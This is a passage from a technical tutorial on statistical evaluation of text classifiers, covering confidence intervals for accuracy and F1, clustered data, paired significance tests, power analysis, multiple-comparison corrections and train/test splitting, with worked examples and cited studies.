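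The bootstrap becomes unreliable when a class has only five test items. If the test set has 1,000 items, most resamples will contain between one and ten from that class, but about one in 150 will contain none. The F1 for the class is then either 0 or undefined, as with the Reuters topics that have no test stories.

If the classifier labels all five items correctly, the bootstrap shows no uncertainty in recall for this class. No resample can contain a missed item, so recall is 1 whenever the class appears. The Wilson interval, by contrast, is 0.566 to 1 for five out of five, and 0.231 to 0.882 for three out of five. No method can give a precise estimate from five items, so it helps to print the counts for such a class next to the macro average.

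Two changes to the bootstrap solve part of the problem. One is to resample within each class separately, so that every class keeps its original number of items and none can disappear from a resample. *Decoupling Parcellation from Classification* (2026) does this for a test set of 81 brain scans, 21 of them from patients with Alzheimer's disease, but the F1 intervals are still between 0.10 and 0.49 wide, with a median of 0.23. The other change, which Anglin proposes for two-class problems, is to add one invented item to each of the four cells of the confusion matrix before resampling. The resamples can then include errors even if the classifier made none on the test set.

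### How well the intervals work

Researchers check interval methods by simulation. They choose a true score, generate many test sets from it, calculate an interval from each, and count how many of the intervals contain the true score.

Bowyer and colleagues tested intervals for accuracy on simulated test sets of 3, 10, 30 and 100 items. They drew 100 true accuracies at random between 0 and 1 and generated 200 test sets of each size for each accuracy. At 100 items, the 95% Wald intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time, and they did worse on smaller test sets. Wilson intervals did well at every size. The 92.5% is an average that includes accuracies near 0 and 1, where the Wald interval is least reliable, so the interval would do better for a classifier with a middling accuracy. But good classifiers often have accuracies near 1. In Anglin's simulations with fewer than 50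 items, Wald intervals for high proportions often contained the true value less than 90% of the time, and sometimes 60% or less.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends the Wald interval for testing language models, arguing that it is valid for large numbers of questions. Bowyer and colleagues accept this for tests with thousands of questions, but object to using it with fewer than a few hundred. For a simple accuracy score, there is little reason to risk using the Wald interval, because the Wilson interval is as easy to calculate and gives almost the same result on large test sets.

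Lam and colleagues compared four intervals for F1. The Wald version is the delta-method interval derived above. The Clopper–Pearson version calculates an interval for F* from exact binomial probabilities and converts its ends to F1. The "Wilson indirect" version does the same with a Wilson interval, and the "Wilson direct" version applies Wilson's approach to F1 itself. The comparison covered three scenarios and six test-set sizes, with a million simulated test sets for each combination. The table shows each interval's coverage when half the items are positive and precision and recall are both 0.80.

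| Interval for F1 | 25 items | 50 items | 100 items | 500 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wald (delta method) | 0.905 | 0.925 | 0.941 | 0.948 |
| Clopper–Pearson | 0.976 | 0.968 | 0.963 | 0.957 |
| Wilson direct | 0.949 | 0.949 | 0.949 | 0.949 |
| Wilson indirect | 0.952 | 0.952 | 0.949 | 0.950 |

The Wald intervals are too narrow on small test sets, and 23% of them extended beyond the range of 0 to 1 when the test set had 25 items. The Clopper–Pearson intervals are wider than necessary. Both Wilson versions have coverage close to 95% throughout.

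At least half the items were positive in all three scenarios, so the sizes in the table don't carry over to rare classes. The relevant size is ν, the number of items that count towards F1. In the scenario shown, ν is about 60 for a test set of 100 items, and Wald coverage is already 0.941. ν is 127 for A and 110 for B, so their delta-method intervals should be adequate. The Wilson indirect method gives similar intervals, 0.634 to 0.777 for A and 0.779 to 0.890 for B.

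Lam and colleagues also tested a version of BERT that finds suggestions in posts from a software forum. The test set had 833 posts, 87 of them suggestions, and F1 was 0.740. The four intervals all began between 0.664 and 0.674 and ended between 0.799 and 0.807, so the choice of method hardly matters here. Reporting an interval is still important, because an earlier team had obtained an F1 of 0.731 with the same model on the same test set, and the difference of 0.009 is much smaller than the interval's width of about 0.13.

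Hsu and colleagues found that the same four methods can also give intervals that are too wide. In a simulation with 150 items, 60 of them positive, a precision of 0.60 and a recall of 0.90, at least 99% of the intervals contained the true F1. With their own method, 94.3% did, and the intervals were about a quarter narrower. Lam and colleagues let the number of positives vary between simulated test sets, as it does when a developer labels a random sample. Hsu and colleagues fixed it, as a developer does by deciding in advance to collect 100 toxic and 100 harmless messages. Fixing the number removes one source of variation, so the interval can be narrower. The effect is small for A and B, whose delta-method intervals with fixed class sizes are 0.642 to 0.780 and 0.788 to 0.897.

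The bootstrap has the most mixed record. When 10% of items were positive, Anglin found that ordinary bootstrap intervals for F1 rarely reached 90% coverage on test sets of 30 to 100 items, and were often below 95% with 100 to 300. Adding the four invented items brought coverage to about 95% in almost every case. Bowyer and colleagues also found ordinary bootstrap intervals for F1 too narrow. They prefer a Bayesian method that adds one to each of the four counts, draws many plausible sets of true proportions and takes percentiles of the resulting F1 scores. It worked well in their simulations, but it had an advantage because its starting assumptions matched the way they generated the data. In further tests without this match, it generally still did at least as well as intervals based on normal theory.

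By contrast, André, Heitz and colleagues (2026), in *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis*, recommend the percentile bootstrap as the most robust choice across many measures. Their study is much closer to real data. For classification, they took the outputs of 19 models on each of 12 medical imaging tasks, fitted a smooth distribution to each set of outputs and treated it as the true population. They then drew 10,000 test sets of each size from 10 to 250 items, with some larger ones for certain measures. The tasks involve images, but accuracy and F1 are calculated from the same kinds of counts for texts.

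For accuracy measured on ten items, typical coverage was close to 95% for the Wilson interval, 91% for the percentile bootstrap and 88% for BCa, a more elaborate bootstrap that is the default in the Python library SciPy. The differences became negligible above about 25 items. Balanced accuracy, which is a macro average, needed roughly 150 items to reach 94% coverage, compared with roughly 50 for plain accuracy.

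The few severe failures mostly involved unbalanced classes. With 50 test items, every failure for accuracy and 18 of the 23 for balanced accuracy occurred on unbalanced data sets. This largely explains the less favourable results for the bootstrap, since Anglin's smallest test sets contained only three to ten positives on average. Takahashi and colleagues found the same weakness in the delta method for macro F1. When 80% of items were in one class and 10% were in each of two others that the classifier handled badly, coverage was 86.4% with 50 items (about five in each rare class), 91.4% with 100 and 94.4% with 500.

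### When several texts share an author or event

All the intervals so far assume independent test items, which is wrong if several come from one author, thread or event. Messages by the same person often share slang and spelling, so a classifier that mislabels one is likely to mislabel others. Ten such messages carry less information than ten unrelated ones, so an interval calculated as if they were independent is too narrow.

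The loss depends on the size of the groups, or clusters, and on how similar the classifier's results are within them, which is measured by the intra-class correlation ρ. It is 0 if results within a cluster are no more alike than results in general, and 1 if the classifier gets either all or none of the texts right in every cluster. With B texts in each cluster, the variance of the score increases by a factor of about 1 + ρ(B − 1), called the design effect. Dividing the number of texts by this factor gives the effective sample size, which replaces n in the Wilson formula. The table shows how the interval for A's accuracy would change if ρ were 0.1, the approximate value in Anglin's simulations.

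| Origin of A's 1,000 messages | Design effect | Effective sample size | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 users, one message each | 1.0 | 1,000 | 0.927 to 0.956 |
| 100 users, 10 messages each | 1.9 | 526 | 0.920 to 0.960 |
| 20 threads, 50 messages each | 5.9 | 169 | 0.897 to 0.969 |

Even a weak correlation matters if the clusters are large. With only 20 clusters, ρ and the variance are uncertain, so the last interval should be slightly wider. Anglin recommends a further correction for this, based on the number of clusters.

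Miller calculates the standard error directly from the results, without estimating ρ. Each item has a score s, such as 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an error, and m is the average score. The clustered standard error is:

√(SE² + Σ (sᵢ − m)(sⱼ − m) / n²)

SE is the ordinary standard error, and the sum runs over all ordered pairs of different items in the same cluster. When results within a cluster tend to agree, most of the products are positive and the clustered standard error is larger than SE. Miller applied the formula to language models' results on three tests. DROP and RACE-H ask several questions about each passage, and MGSM contains the same mathematics questions in several languages. The standard errors are in points out of 100.

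| Test | Questions | Clusters | Ordinary standard error | Clustered standard error | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 | 3.05 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 | 1.88 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.10 |

The variance increases with the square of the ratio, so the 9,622 questions in DROP give only as much precision as about 1,030 independent ones. Miller recommends reporting the number of clusters next to the number of questions.

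For F1 and macro F1, the simplest solution is to resample clusters instead of single texts. In the cluster bootstrap, a researcher draws authors at random with replacement and keeps all the texts of each author drawn. The hierarchical bootstrap also resamples the texts within each of those authors. Anglin compared the two on simulated classifiers with an average accuracy of 0.90. To stabilise both methods, Anglin added an invented author with one correct and one wrong result. With 20 authors and about 30 texts each, coverage was 91.7% for the cluster bootstrap and 94.7% for the hierarchical one. With about three texts per author, the cluster bootstrap's coverage was close to 95%, while the hierarchical bootstrap's intervals were too wide. The ordinary bootstrap, which ignores authors, had a coverage of about 92% even then.

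These corrections need enough clusters. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, clustered standard errors still gave intervals that were too narrow on small test sets, and only a Bayesian model of the clusters had the right coverage. Researchers also need to decide which population the score should describe. If a forum will use a classifier only on authors already in the test set, the choice of authors adds no sampling error, so there is less need to resample them.

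### What the intervals leave out

A confidence interval accounts for random variation in which test items were drawn from a source, but not for a change of source. B's F1 interval of 0.786 to 0.898 applies when half the messages are toxic. At 10% prevalence, B's expected F1 is 0.593, far below that interval. Applying the delta method to this recomputed score, with the standard errors of both recall and the true negative rate, gives an interval of roughly 0.47 to 0.72, more than twice as wide as the original.

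The interval also doesn't account for labelling errors. Suppose 10 of A's 27 false positives were toxic messages that the annotators had overlooked. A's correct F1 would then be 0.773 instead of 0.711, still just inside the published interval. With ten times as many messages and the same share of labelling errors, the interval would narrow to between 0.688 and 0.733 and no longer contain the correct value, because more data reduces the effect of chance but not of consistent labelling mistakes.

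Each interval also applies to only one trained classifier. That is enough for a forum that plans to install A as it is. A researcher who recommends the method behind A also needs to know how much the score changes when the classifier is retrained, and resampling a single set of predictions can't show that.

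## Test the difference between two classifiers

On the published figures, A leads B by 0.093 in accuracy. The two test sets are independent samples, so the standard errors of the two accuracies combine to give a standard error for the difference of √(0.0073² + 0.0252²) = 0.026. The 95% interval for A's lead is therefore 0.041 to 0.145, which excludes zero. B leads A by 0.131 in F1, and the same calculation gives an interval of 0.040 to 0.222, which also excludes zero. A's lead in accuracy and B's lead in F1 both seem larger than chance can explain.

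The arithmetic is correct in both cases, but the difference in scores may come partly or wholly from the test sets, which have different proportions of toxic messages. The best remedy is to run both classifiers on the same messages, which removes the difference between the test sets and makes the comparison more precise.

### Why a shared test set gives a sharper comparison

Suppose that a forum labels 1,000 of its own messages, 200 of them toxic, and runs both classifiers on them. A labels 900 correctly and B 880. (A's true negative rate is slightly lower than before, at 0.95. Its recall and both of B's rates are unchanged.)

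| | B right | B wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A right | 855 | 45 | 900 |
| A wrong | 25 | 75 | 100 |
| Total | 880 | 120 | 1,000 |

Some messages are hard for both classifiers. If a shared test set happens to contain many of them, both accuracies fall, but the difference between them changes much less. On separate test sets, one classifier may get more hard messages than the other, which adds to the uncertainty in the difference.

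The variance of a difference shows how much this matters. For two independent test sets, the variances of the two accuracies add up:

p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂

When two classifiers have accuracies of 0.900 and 0.880 on separate test sets of 1,000 items each, the variance of the difference is (0.0900 + 0.1056)/1,000. The standard error is 0.0140, and the 95% interval for the 2-point difference is −0.7 to 4.7 points.

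For a shared test set, give each item a value d, which is 1 if only A is right, −1 if only B is right, and 0 if both are right or both wrong. The difference in accuracy is the average of d. If b is the share of items that only A gets right and c the share that only B gets right, d has a mean of b − c. The mean of d² is b + c, so the variance of the average is:

(b + c − (b − c)²)/n

Here b is 0.045 and c is 0.025, so the variance of the difference is (0.070 − 0.0004)/1,000. The standard error is 0.0083, and the interval is 0.4 to 3.6 points. The accuracies are the same as before, but the interval now excludes zero.

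The paired variance is the unpaired variance minus twice the covariance between the two classifiers' results. If their errors were unrelated, both would be right on 0.900 × 0.880 = 79.2% of items. In fact both are right on 85.5%, so the covariance is 0.855 − 0.792 = 0.063, and the paired variance is 0.1956 − 2 × 0.063 = 0.0696. Bowyer and colleagues point out that a negative correlation could make the paired interval wider. This would require classifiers that tend to fail on different items, which is unlikely when some texts are harder than others.

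Two scores can come from different items even when both models ran on the same test set. *Towards Robust Numerical Claim Verification* (2026) tests a language model on a set of factual claims before and after further training. With each model's unreadable answers left out, the original model scored 95.31% and the retrained one 93.20%. On the 469 claims that both models answered readably, the gap shrank from 2.11 points to 1.07, with an interval that included zero. With unreadable answers counted as errors, the retrained model led by 33.6 points, because the original model often failed to give a readable answer. Pairing made the comparison fair, but only for claims that the original model could answer readably.

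### McNemar's test for accuracy

A significance test starts from the null hypothesis that the two classifiers are equally good. It gives a p-value, which is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if that hypothesis is true. By convention, a difference is significant if p is below 0.05.

McNemar's test is the standard choice for comparing accuracy on a shared test set, according to Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020), in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*. It uses only the items on which exactly one classifier is right:

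1. Count the items that only A gets right (45) and those that only B gets right (25).
2. If the classifiers are equally accurate, each of these 70 disagreements is equally likely to favour either one, like a coin toss.
3. Calculate (45 − 25)² / (45 + 25) = 5.71 and compare it with a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom. This gives p = 0.017.
4. If there are few disagreements, use exact coin-toss probabilities instead. The chance that 70 tosses split at least as unevenly as 45 to 25 is 0.022.

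The *evalci* software library (Chandrahas, 2026) switches to the exact version of the test when there are fewer than 25 disagreements. An intermediate version, the mid-p test, counts only half the probability of the observed split and gives a p-value of 0.017 here.

McNemar's test works for any number of classes, since it uses only whether each label is right. It can also compare recall if applied only to the toxic messages, and true negative rates if applied only to the harmless ones. The Stuart–Maxwell test, which *'Ghaib in Translation' aka Unseen Harm* (2026) describes as an extension of McNemar's to three or more classes, instead tests whether two classifiers use each label equally often. Two classifiers could do so and still differ greatly in accuracy.

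Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, simulated comparisons with 15 to 100 items and recommends the mid-p test and an interval by Bonett and Price for test sets this small. The interval adds one to each of the two disagreement counts and two to the number of items, then applies the paired formula. For A and B it gives 0.3 to 3.7 points, almost the same as the ordinary paired interval. But if two classifiers never disagree on a 20-item test, the ordinary interval has zero width, while Bonett and Price's extends 12.6 points to either side of zero.

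Arawjo found that no bootstrap interval for paired right-or-wrong results reached its stated coverage, even with 100 items. Bowyer and colleagues also found the bootstrap too optimistic on small paired sets, and recommend a Bayesian model of the two correlated results instead. In Arawjo's simulations, the Bonett–Price interval had better worst-case coverage than that model and was much faster to calculate. It is also simple enough to calculate by hand, so it is the more practical default.

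### Paired bootstrap and randomization for F1

McNemar's test doesn't apply to F1, because F1 is not an average of right and wrong answers. Two resampling methods do apply, and both need the true label and both predicted labels for every item. The first, the paired bootstrap, gives an interval for the difference in F1. It draws items as the bootstrap for a single score does, but keeps both classifiers' predictions for each item and computes the difference between their F1 scores on each resample. If the interval between the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of these differences excludes zero, the difference is significant at the 5% level. Drawing separate resamples for the two classifiers would lose the benefit of the shared test set.

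Approximate randomization gives a p-value instead:

1. Calculate the observed difference in F1.
2. For each item, toss a coin and swap the two classifiers' predictions if it comes up heads.
3. Recalculate both F1 scores and their difference.
4. Repeat this 10,000 times and count how often the difference is at least as far from zero as the observed one. Add one to this count and to the number of repeats, then divide.

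If the classifiers' predictions were interchangeable, swapping them would make no systematic difference, so the shuffled differences show what chance alone can produce. Both methods also work for macro F1, precision, MCC and accuracy, although McNemar's test is quicker for accuracy.

On the forum's messages, A catches 140 toxic messages with 40 false alarms, and B catches 160 with 80. A has an F1 of 0.737 and B has 0.727. To find an interval for the difference, we also need to know where the two disagree:

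| | Both right | Only A right | Only B right | Neither right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic | 138 | 2 | 22 | 38 |
| Harmless | 717 | 43 | 3 | 37 |

The delta method, applied to the paired results, gives an interval of −0.029 to 0.048 for A's lead in F1. A bootstrap should give nearly the same range on a test set of this size. On the same messages, then, A's lead is significant in accuracy but not in F1.

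Two equal gaps in score can have different p-values, even on the same test set. *Which Sections of a Research Paper Best Reveal Its Research Methods?* (2026) tested whether classifiers did better with selected parts of a paper's full text than with only its title and abstract. The language models DeepSeek-LLM-7B and Llama-3-8B each gained 0.0559 in micro F1. With 5,000 random swaps, p was 0.0118 for DeepSeek and 0.0002 for Llama, the lowest value that 5,000 swaps can give. Llama's p-value was probably lower because the extra text changed fewer of its labels, so a larger share of the changes were improvements.

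### Overlapping intervals do not show equality

Two classifiers can differ in accuracy even when their separate intervals overlap, though readers often take overlap to mean that there is no real difference. On the forum's messages, the Wilson interval for accuracy is 0.880 to 0.917 for A and 0.858 to 0.899 for B. These intervals overlap considerably, but the paired interval for the difference excludes zero.

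Requiring that two 95% confidence intervals not overlap is too strict even for independent test sets. The intervals stop overlapping only when the gap between the scores exceeds 1.96 times the sum of their standard errors. But the standard error of an independent difference is the square root of the sum of the squared standard errors, which is always smaller than that sum. When the two standard errors are equal, the required gap is 1.41 times as large as necessary. Shared test items usually reduce the standard error of the difference further. If two 95% intervals do not overlap, however, the difference is significant.

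*PaperCritic* (2026), for example, presents a model that assesses the soundness of research papers and compares it with larger models on the same 100 papers. The model's macro F1 is 45.1% (interval 39.2% to 50.8%), and Claude Opus 5's is 39.1% (interval 34.1% to 44.1%). The two intervals overlap by almost five points, but the paired bootstrap interval for the difference is 0.3 to 11.8 points, which excludes zero.

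A paired interval that includes zero doesn't show that the classifiers are equal either. The F1 difference between A and B is not significant, but B's recall is 0.10 higher and A's true negative rate is 0.05 higher. McNemar's test gives p-values below 0.001 for both differences. The two classifiers make quite different errors that produce similar F1 scores.

Researchers can use an equivalence test to show that two scores are practically equal. They choose a margin, which is the largest difference they would consider unimportant, and check whether the 90% interval for the difference lies entirely between minus and plus that margin. *Do We Still Need Fine-Tuned Classifiers?* (2026) uses this method with a margin of 2 points to compare a general-purpose model with specially trained classifiers. For A and B, the 90% interval for the F1 difference is −0.022 to 0.042, so the test would not establish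 equivalence with a margin of 0.02. The forum's data don't show that the F1 scores differ or that they are practically the same.

### How many items a comparison needs

The power of a test is the probability of getting a significant result when a true difference of a given size exists. Researchers usually aim for at least 80%.

The necessary number of items follows from the standard error. A result is significant at the 5% level if the observed difference is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. The observed difference varies around the true one, and it has an 80% chance of being no more than 0.84 standard errors below it. The true difference must therefore be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors from zero. If δ is the true difference and v is the variance per item, the standard error is √(v/n). Solving for n gives:

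n = 2.80² × v / δ² = 7.85 × v / δ²

For a gap of 2 points with the variances calculated earlier:

- Shared test set: 7.85 × 0.0696 / 0.0004, or roughly 1,400 items.
- Separate test sets: 7.85 × 0.1956 / 0.0004, or roughly 3,800 items for each classifier.

Separate sets would therefore need about 7,700 labelled messages in total, more than five times as many as a shared set. A test on the forum's 1,000 messages would detect a true gap of this size only about two-thirds of the time.

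On a shared set, v depends mainly on how often exactly one of the two classifiers is right. The table gives the number of shared items needed for 80% power.

| Exactly one right | Gap of 2 points | Gap of 1 point | Gap of 0.5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of items | 970 | 3,900 | 15,700 |
| 7% of items | 1,400 | 5,500 | 22,000 |
| 10% of items | 2,000 | 7,800 | 31,400 |

Halving the gap between two classifiers roughly quadruples the number of test items needed to detect it. Detecting improvements of less than one point, which are common in published comparisons, therefore requires test sets far larger than most papers use.

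Researchers have to estimate the disagreement rate before they collect the test set, and Card and colleagues suggest doing this by running both classifiers on validation data. Among models submitted to SQuAD 2.0, a reading-comprehension benchmark, accuracy differences and agreement rates on validation data each had a correlation of 0.99 with those on test data. Card and colleagues also warn against using the observed difference to calculate power afterwards, because this only restates the p-value. The forum can use its results to plan a larger test set, but not to strengthen its conclusion from the current one.

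Low power also distorts the results that reach significance. In an example by Card and colleagues, a new model is truly 2 percentage points more accurate than an old one, and on 10% of items one model is right and the other is wrong. With 500 test items, power is only about 25%. The observed gap has to be unusually large to reach significance, so significant results overstate the true gain by a factor of 1.9 on average. With 2,000 items, power is nearly 80% and the factor falls to 1.1.

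### Power in the GLUE tasks

Card and colleagues applied this reasoning to GLUE, then a leading collection of language-understanding tasks. For each task, they estimated the smallest gain over the best model of May 2020 that a test could detect with 80% power. They compared that figure with the average gain in papers that claimed a new best result.

| Task | Test items | Smallest detectable gain (points) | Average claimed gain (points) |
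|---|---|---|---|
| WNLI | 147 | 5.26 | 1.72 |
| MRPC | 1,725 | 1.62 | 0.63 |
| SST-2 | 1,821 | 1.02 | 0.57 |
| RTE | 3,000 | 1.23 | 3.89 |
| QNLI | 5,463 | 0.55 | 1.31 |
| QQP | 390,965 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

On the three smallest test sets, typical gains were too small to detect reliably. Card and colleagues also examined 57 claims of improvement from 14 papers, most of which had not reported a significance test. They estimated that 46% of the comparisons had adequate power and that about 51% of the gains would have been significant. Both figures are approximate because the researchers had to predict how often the compared models agreed, based on the outputs of ten other models.

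The figures describe the GLUE leaderboard of 2020. Bowman and Dahl (2021) reported in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* that the best scores approached or exceeded human performance on all nine tasks. As accuracy rises, the remaining gains get smaller and harder to detect. Bowman and Dahl estimate that detecting an improvement from 98% to 98.1% takes about 100 times as much data as detecting one from 80% to 81%.

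That estimate is probably too high. A gap one-tenth as large needs 100 times as many items only if the models disagree equally often, and highly accurate models disagree less often because they make fewer errors. The formula that Card and colleagues fitted to GLUE models predicts disagreement on about 12.5% of items at 80% accuracy and 1.6% at 98%. At these rates, the larger improvement needs about 9,800 items and the smaller one about 126,000, or 13 times as many. Even so, few labelled test sets have 126,000 items.

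### How often papers test differences

More recent audits suggest that testing is still uncommon. For *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 papers that introduced language model benchmarks at leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Only 16.0% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues (2025), in *False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?*, reviewed papers from a 2023 conference on medical imaging, 126 of them about classification. More than 80% claimed to outperform earlier methods, but only 13% of the classification papers tested significance. The median gain in accuracy was 0.01 and the median test set had 500 images. For 86% of the classification papers, the reviewers estimated a more than 5% chance that the top method was no better than the runner-up. The papers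 did not report how often the two methods were right on the same images, so the reviewers had to make an assumption, but varying it hardly changed the result. They concluded that showing a gain of 0.01 would take at least eight times the median number of images.

The use of significance tests varies between fields and within them. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026), a survey of methods that create artificial training examples for rare classes, found that papers in a sample of the wider literature tested significance less often than those in its main collection. Audits of prominent papers may therefore overstate how common significance testing is.

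### Testing many models

If a researcher compares 20 new classifiers with a baseline and none is truly better or worse, each test has a 5% chance of a false positive. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. The chance is usually lower when the tests share items and a baseline, but still well above 5%.

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance threshold by the number of tests, so with a threshold of 0.05 and 20 tests, each p-value must be below 0.0025. Holm's method gives the same protection against false positives but misses fewer real differences. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and multiplies the smallest by the number of tests, the next by one less, and so on. If an adjusted value is lower than the one before it, the method raises it to match.

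*Medical Specialty Prediction from Bangla Patient Narratives* (2026) applies the method to classifiers that predict a medical specialty from patients' descriptions of their symptoms. All the classifiers ran on the same 546 descriptions.

| Pair | Only first right | Only second right | p | Multiplied by | Adjusted p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVM, Bi-LSTM | 51 | 22 | 0.0010 | 4 | 0.0040 |
| Gemini, Grok | 17 | 6 | 0.0347 | 3 | 0.1041 |
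| XLM-RoBERTa, Grok | 28 | 39 | 0.2218 | 2 | 0.4436 |
| SVM, XLM-RoBERTa | 31 | 38 | 0.4701 | 1 | 0.4701 |

Gemini's lead over Grok is significant on its own but not after the correction. *PaperCritic* compares its model with five others but does not correct its intervals. The interval for its model's lead over Claude Opus 5 corresponds to a p-value of about 0.04, which would not meet the Bonferroni threshold of 0.01.

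A correction for multiple comparisons should cover every comparison the researchers made, including those they left out of the paper. A ranking of nine models implies 36 comparisons, one for each pair. Chandrahas tested such a ranking, based on published accuracies on MMLU, a multiple-choice test with 14,042 questions. After Holm's correction, three of the eight gaps between neighbouring models (0.8, 1.0 and 1.3 points) were not significant. Only the overall accuracies were public, so Chandrahas had to treat the results as independent. More of the gaps would probably have been significant in a paired test.

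Simple corrections can be too strict when many comparisons share items. Arawjo recommends the Romano–Wolf method for p-values if there are at least 30 items, because it uses resampling to account for the overlap between comparisons.

### One test set and one training run

A statistically significant difference may be too small to be useful. Zhu, Mak and colleagues (2020), in *NLPStatTest*, point out that two systems almost never perform exactly equally, so a large enough test set will make even a tiny difference significant. On GLUE's largest test set, a gain of 0.11 points was detectable. A paper should therefore report the size of the difference with its interval, so readers can judge whether it matters for their purpose.

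The tests also assume independent items. If several messages come from one author, a paired bootstrap can draw authors instead of messages.

A significant difference, like an interval for a single score, applies only to the trained classifiers. A claim about the training methods must also allow for variation between runs. Suppose A and B each came from a single run, and accuracy varies between runs of either method with a standard deviation of 0.54 points, as in one of the published BERT results on ohsumed. The standard error of the difference between the methods would be roughly √(0.83² + 0.54² + 0.54²) = 1.13 points. The interval for A's lead, previously 0.4 to 3.6 points, would widen to about −0.2 to 4.2, and the evidence for A's method would no longer be significant. Averaging five runs of each method would narrow the interval to about 0.2 to 3.8.

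*On Uncertainty In Natural Language Processing* (2024) recommends testing for significance and reporting the mean and standard deviation over several runs. It acknowledges that many researchers lack the resources to run large models repeatedly. Repeated runs also do not correct for one classifier having been tuned more than the other.

More training runs on one data set cannot show that a method works better on others. *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology* (2026), a review of earlier work, notes that significance and effect sizes also depend on the sample and on shifts between domains. Researchers therefore often compare methods on several data sets, but these count as separate evidence only if they come from different sources. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* found 775 data sets in its main collection of papers, but they came from only 491 sources. New methods beat the original by more similar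 margins on data sets from the same source than on unrelated ones. Winning on ten subsets of one forum's messages is therefore much weaker evidence than winning on messages from ten forums.

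## Decide how much data to hold out and how often to split

Developers who start with a single collection of labelled texts have to decide how many to keep for testing. More training texts usually make a better classifier, while more test texts make the score more precise. These aims conflict in small collections, which are common. *Crossing the Validation Crisis* (Eve, Varoquaux and Moreau, 2026) reports that among the most heavily used fifth of the datasets on OpenML, a public repository, more than half had fewer than 1,000 items.

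The table shows the choice for 1,000 labelled texts, 10% of them positive, and a classifier with an accuracy of about 0.90 and a recall of 0.70. The margin is 1.96 standard errors, and the last column gives Wilson intervals.

| Test share | Training texts | Test texts | Margin for accuracy | Positive test texts | 95% interval for recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 900 | 100 | ±5.9 points | 10 | 0.397 to 0.892 |
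| 20% | 800 | 200 | ±4.2 points | 20 | 0.481 to 0.855 |
| 50% | 500 | 500 | ±2.6 points | 50 | 0.562 to 0.809 |

Increasing the test set from 10% to 50% of the data more than halves the margin of error for accuracy, but leaves 400 fewer texts for training. Even with the larger test set, the interval for recall is about 25 percentage points wide.

### What fewer training texts cost

A learning curve shows how a classifier's score changes with the number of training texts. In *Train After You Measure*, Lucca (2026) measured learning curves for three classifiers that sort a person's emails by type, testing all three on the same 135 emails. One was a simple model based on word and character counts, and the other two were small language models that Lucca trained further on the labelled emails. The table gives their accuracy, averaged over two runs.

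| Training emails | Word-count classifier | Smaller language model | Larger language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.681 | 0.493 | – |
| 100 | 0.704 | 0.674 | 0.696 |
| 200 | 0.741 | 0.704 | – |
| 300 | 0.733 | 0.778 | – |
| 400 | 0.752 | 0.785 | 0.778 |
| 587 | 0.733 | 0.741 | 0.767 |

Suppose two teams each have 400 labelled emails. One uses a 50/50 split and trains on 200, and the other uses a 75/25 split and trains on 300. If the first team reports the smaller language model (0.704) and the second the word-count classifier (0.733), the word-count classifier seems better by 2.9 points. If the teams swap classifiers, the language model seems better by 3.7 points. Neither comparison separates the effect of the classifier from the effect of the amount of training data.

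Lucca's test set is too small to show exactly how many training emails it takes for the classifiers' ranking to change. Each test email accounts for 0.74 percentage points of accuracy, and the 95% interval for the word-count classifier's final accuracy is 0.653 to 0.801. From 100 training emails onwards, the language models differ from the word-count classifier by at most six test emails. At 50 training emails, the gap is about 25 test emails, and the smaller language model gained 18 points when its training set grew from 50 to 100 emails.

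Learning curves usually flatten, so the split ratio matters most when training data are scarce. In *Fine-Tuned 'Small' LLMs (Still) Significantly Outperform Zero-Shot Generative AI Models* (2024), the macro F1 of one language model levelled off at roughly 200 to 500 training texts. Rare classes need more training data. *A Supervised Machine Learning Approach for Assessing Grant Peer Review Reports* (2024) increased the training set from 500 to 2,500 sentences and found the largest gains in the most unbalanced categories, with little further improvement after about 2,000. Similarly, when the training set for Lucca's larger language model grew from 400 to 587 emails, accuracy fell slightly but macro F1 rose from 0.536 to 0.581.

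The number of training texts is more informative than the split ratio when you compare two papers. An 80/20 split leaves 800 texts for training from a collection of 1,000 and 8,000 from a collection of 10,000.

### Stratified splits

A random split can give the test set too many or too few positives. If 100 of 1,000 texts are positive, a random test set of 100 texts will contain 10 positives on average, but the number will vary between about 5 and 15. A stratified split avoids this by dividing each class separately in the same ratio, so the test set has exactly 10.

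Stratification takes almost no extra work, but its benefit depends on the classifier. Eve and colleagues tested it on image classifiers with balanced classes. It hardly changed the variance of the scores for three networks that had learned the task. It halved the variance of accuracy for a fourth, which often gave nearly every image the same label, because such a classifier's accuracy follows the class proportions of the test set.

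Stratification can't make up for a shortage of examples. Lucca stratified by email type, but the test set still had only one commercial offer and two spam emails. Stratification also preserves the proportions of the collection, which may differ from those in the data the classifier will be used on.

### What one split, many splits and k folds estimate

There are three common ways to divide a collection:

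- With a single hold-out split, developers train once and test once.
- With repeated random splits, they draw a new training and test set each time, retrain the classifier and average the scores. Some texts may appear in several test sets and others in none.
- With k-fold cross-validation, they test on each of k equal folds in turn, so each text appears in exactly one test set.

The score from a single split describes one trained classifier. The other two methods train a different classifier each time, so their average describes the training method. Ten-fold cross-validation on 1,000 texts estimates how well the method does on average when it has 900 training texts. (F1 needs pooled counts instead of an average over folds.)

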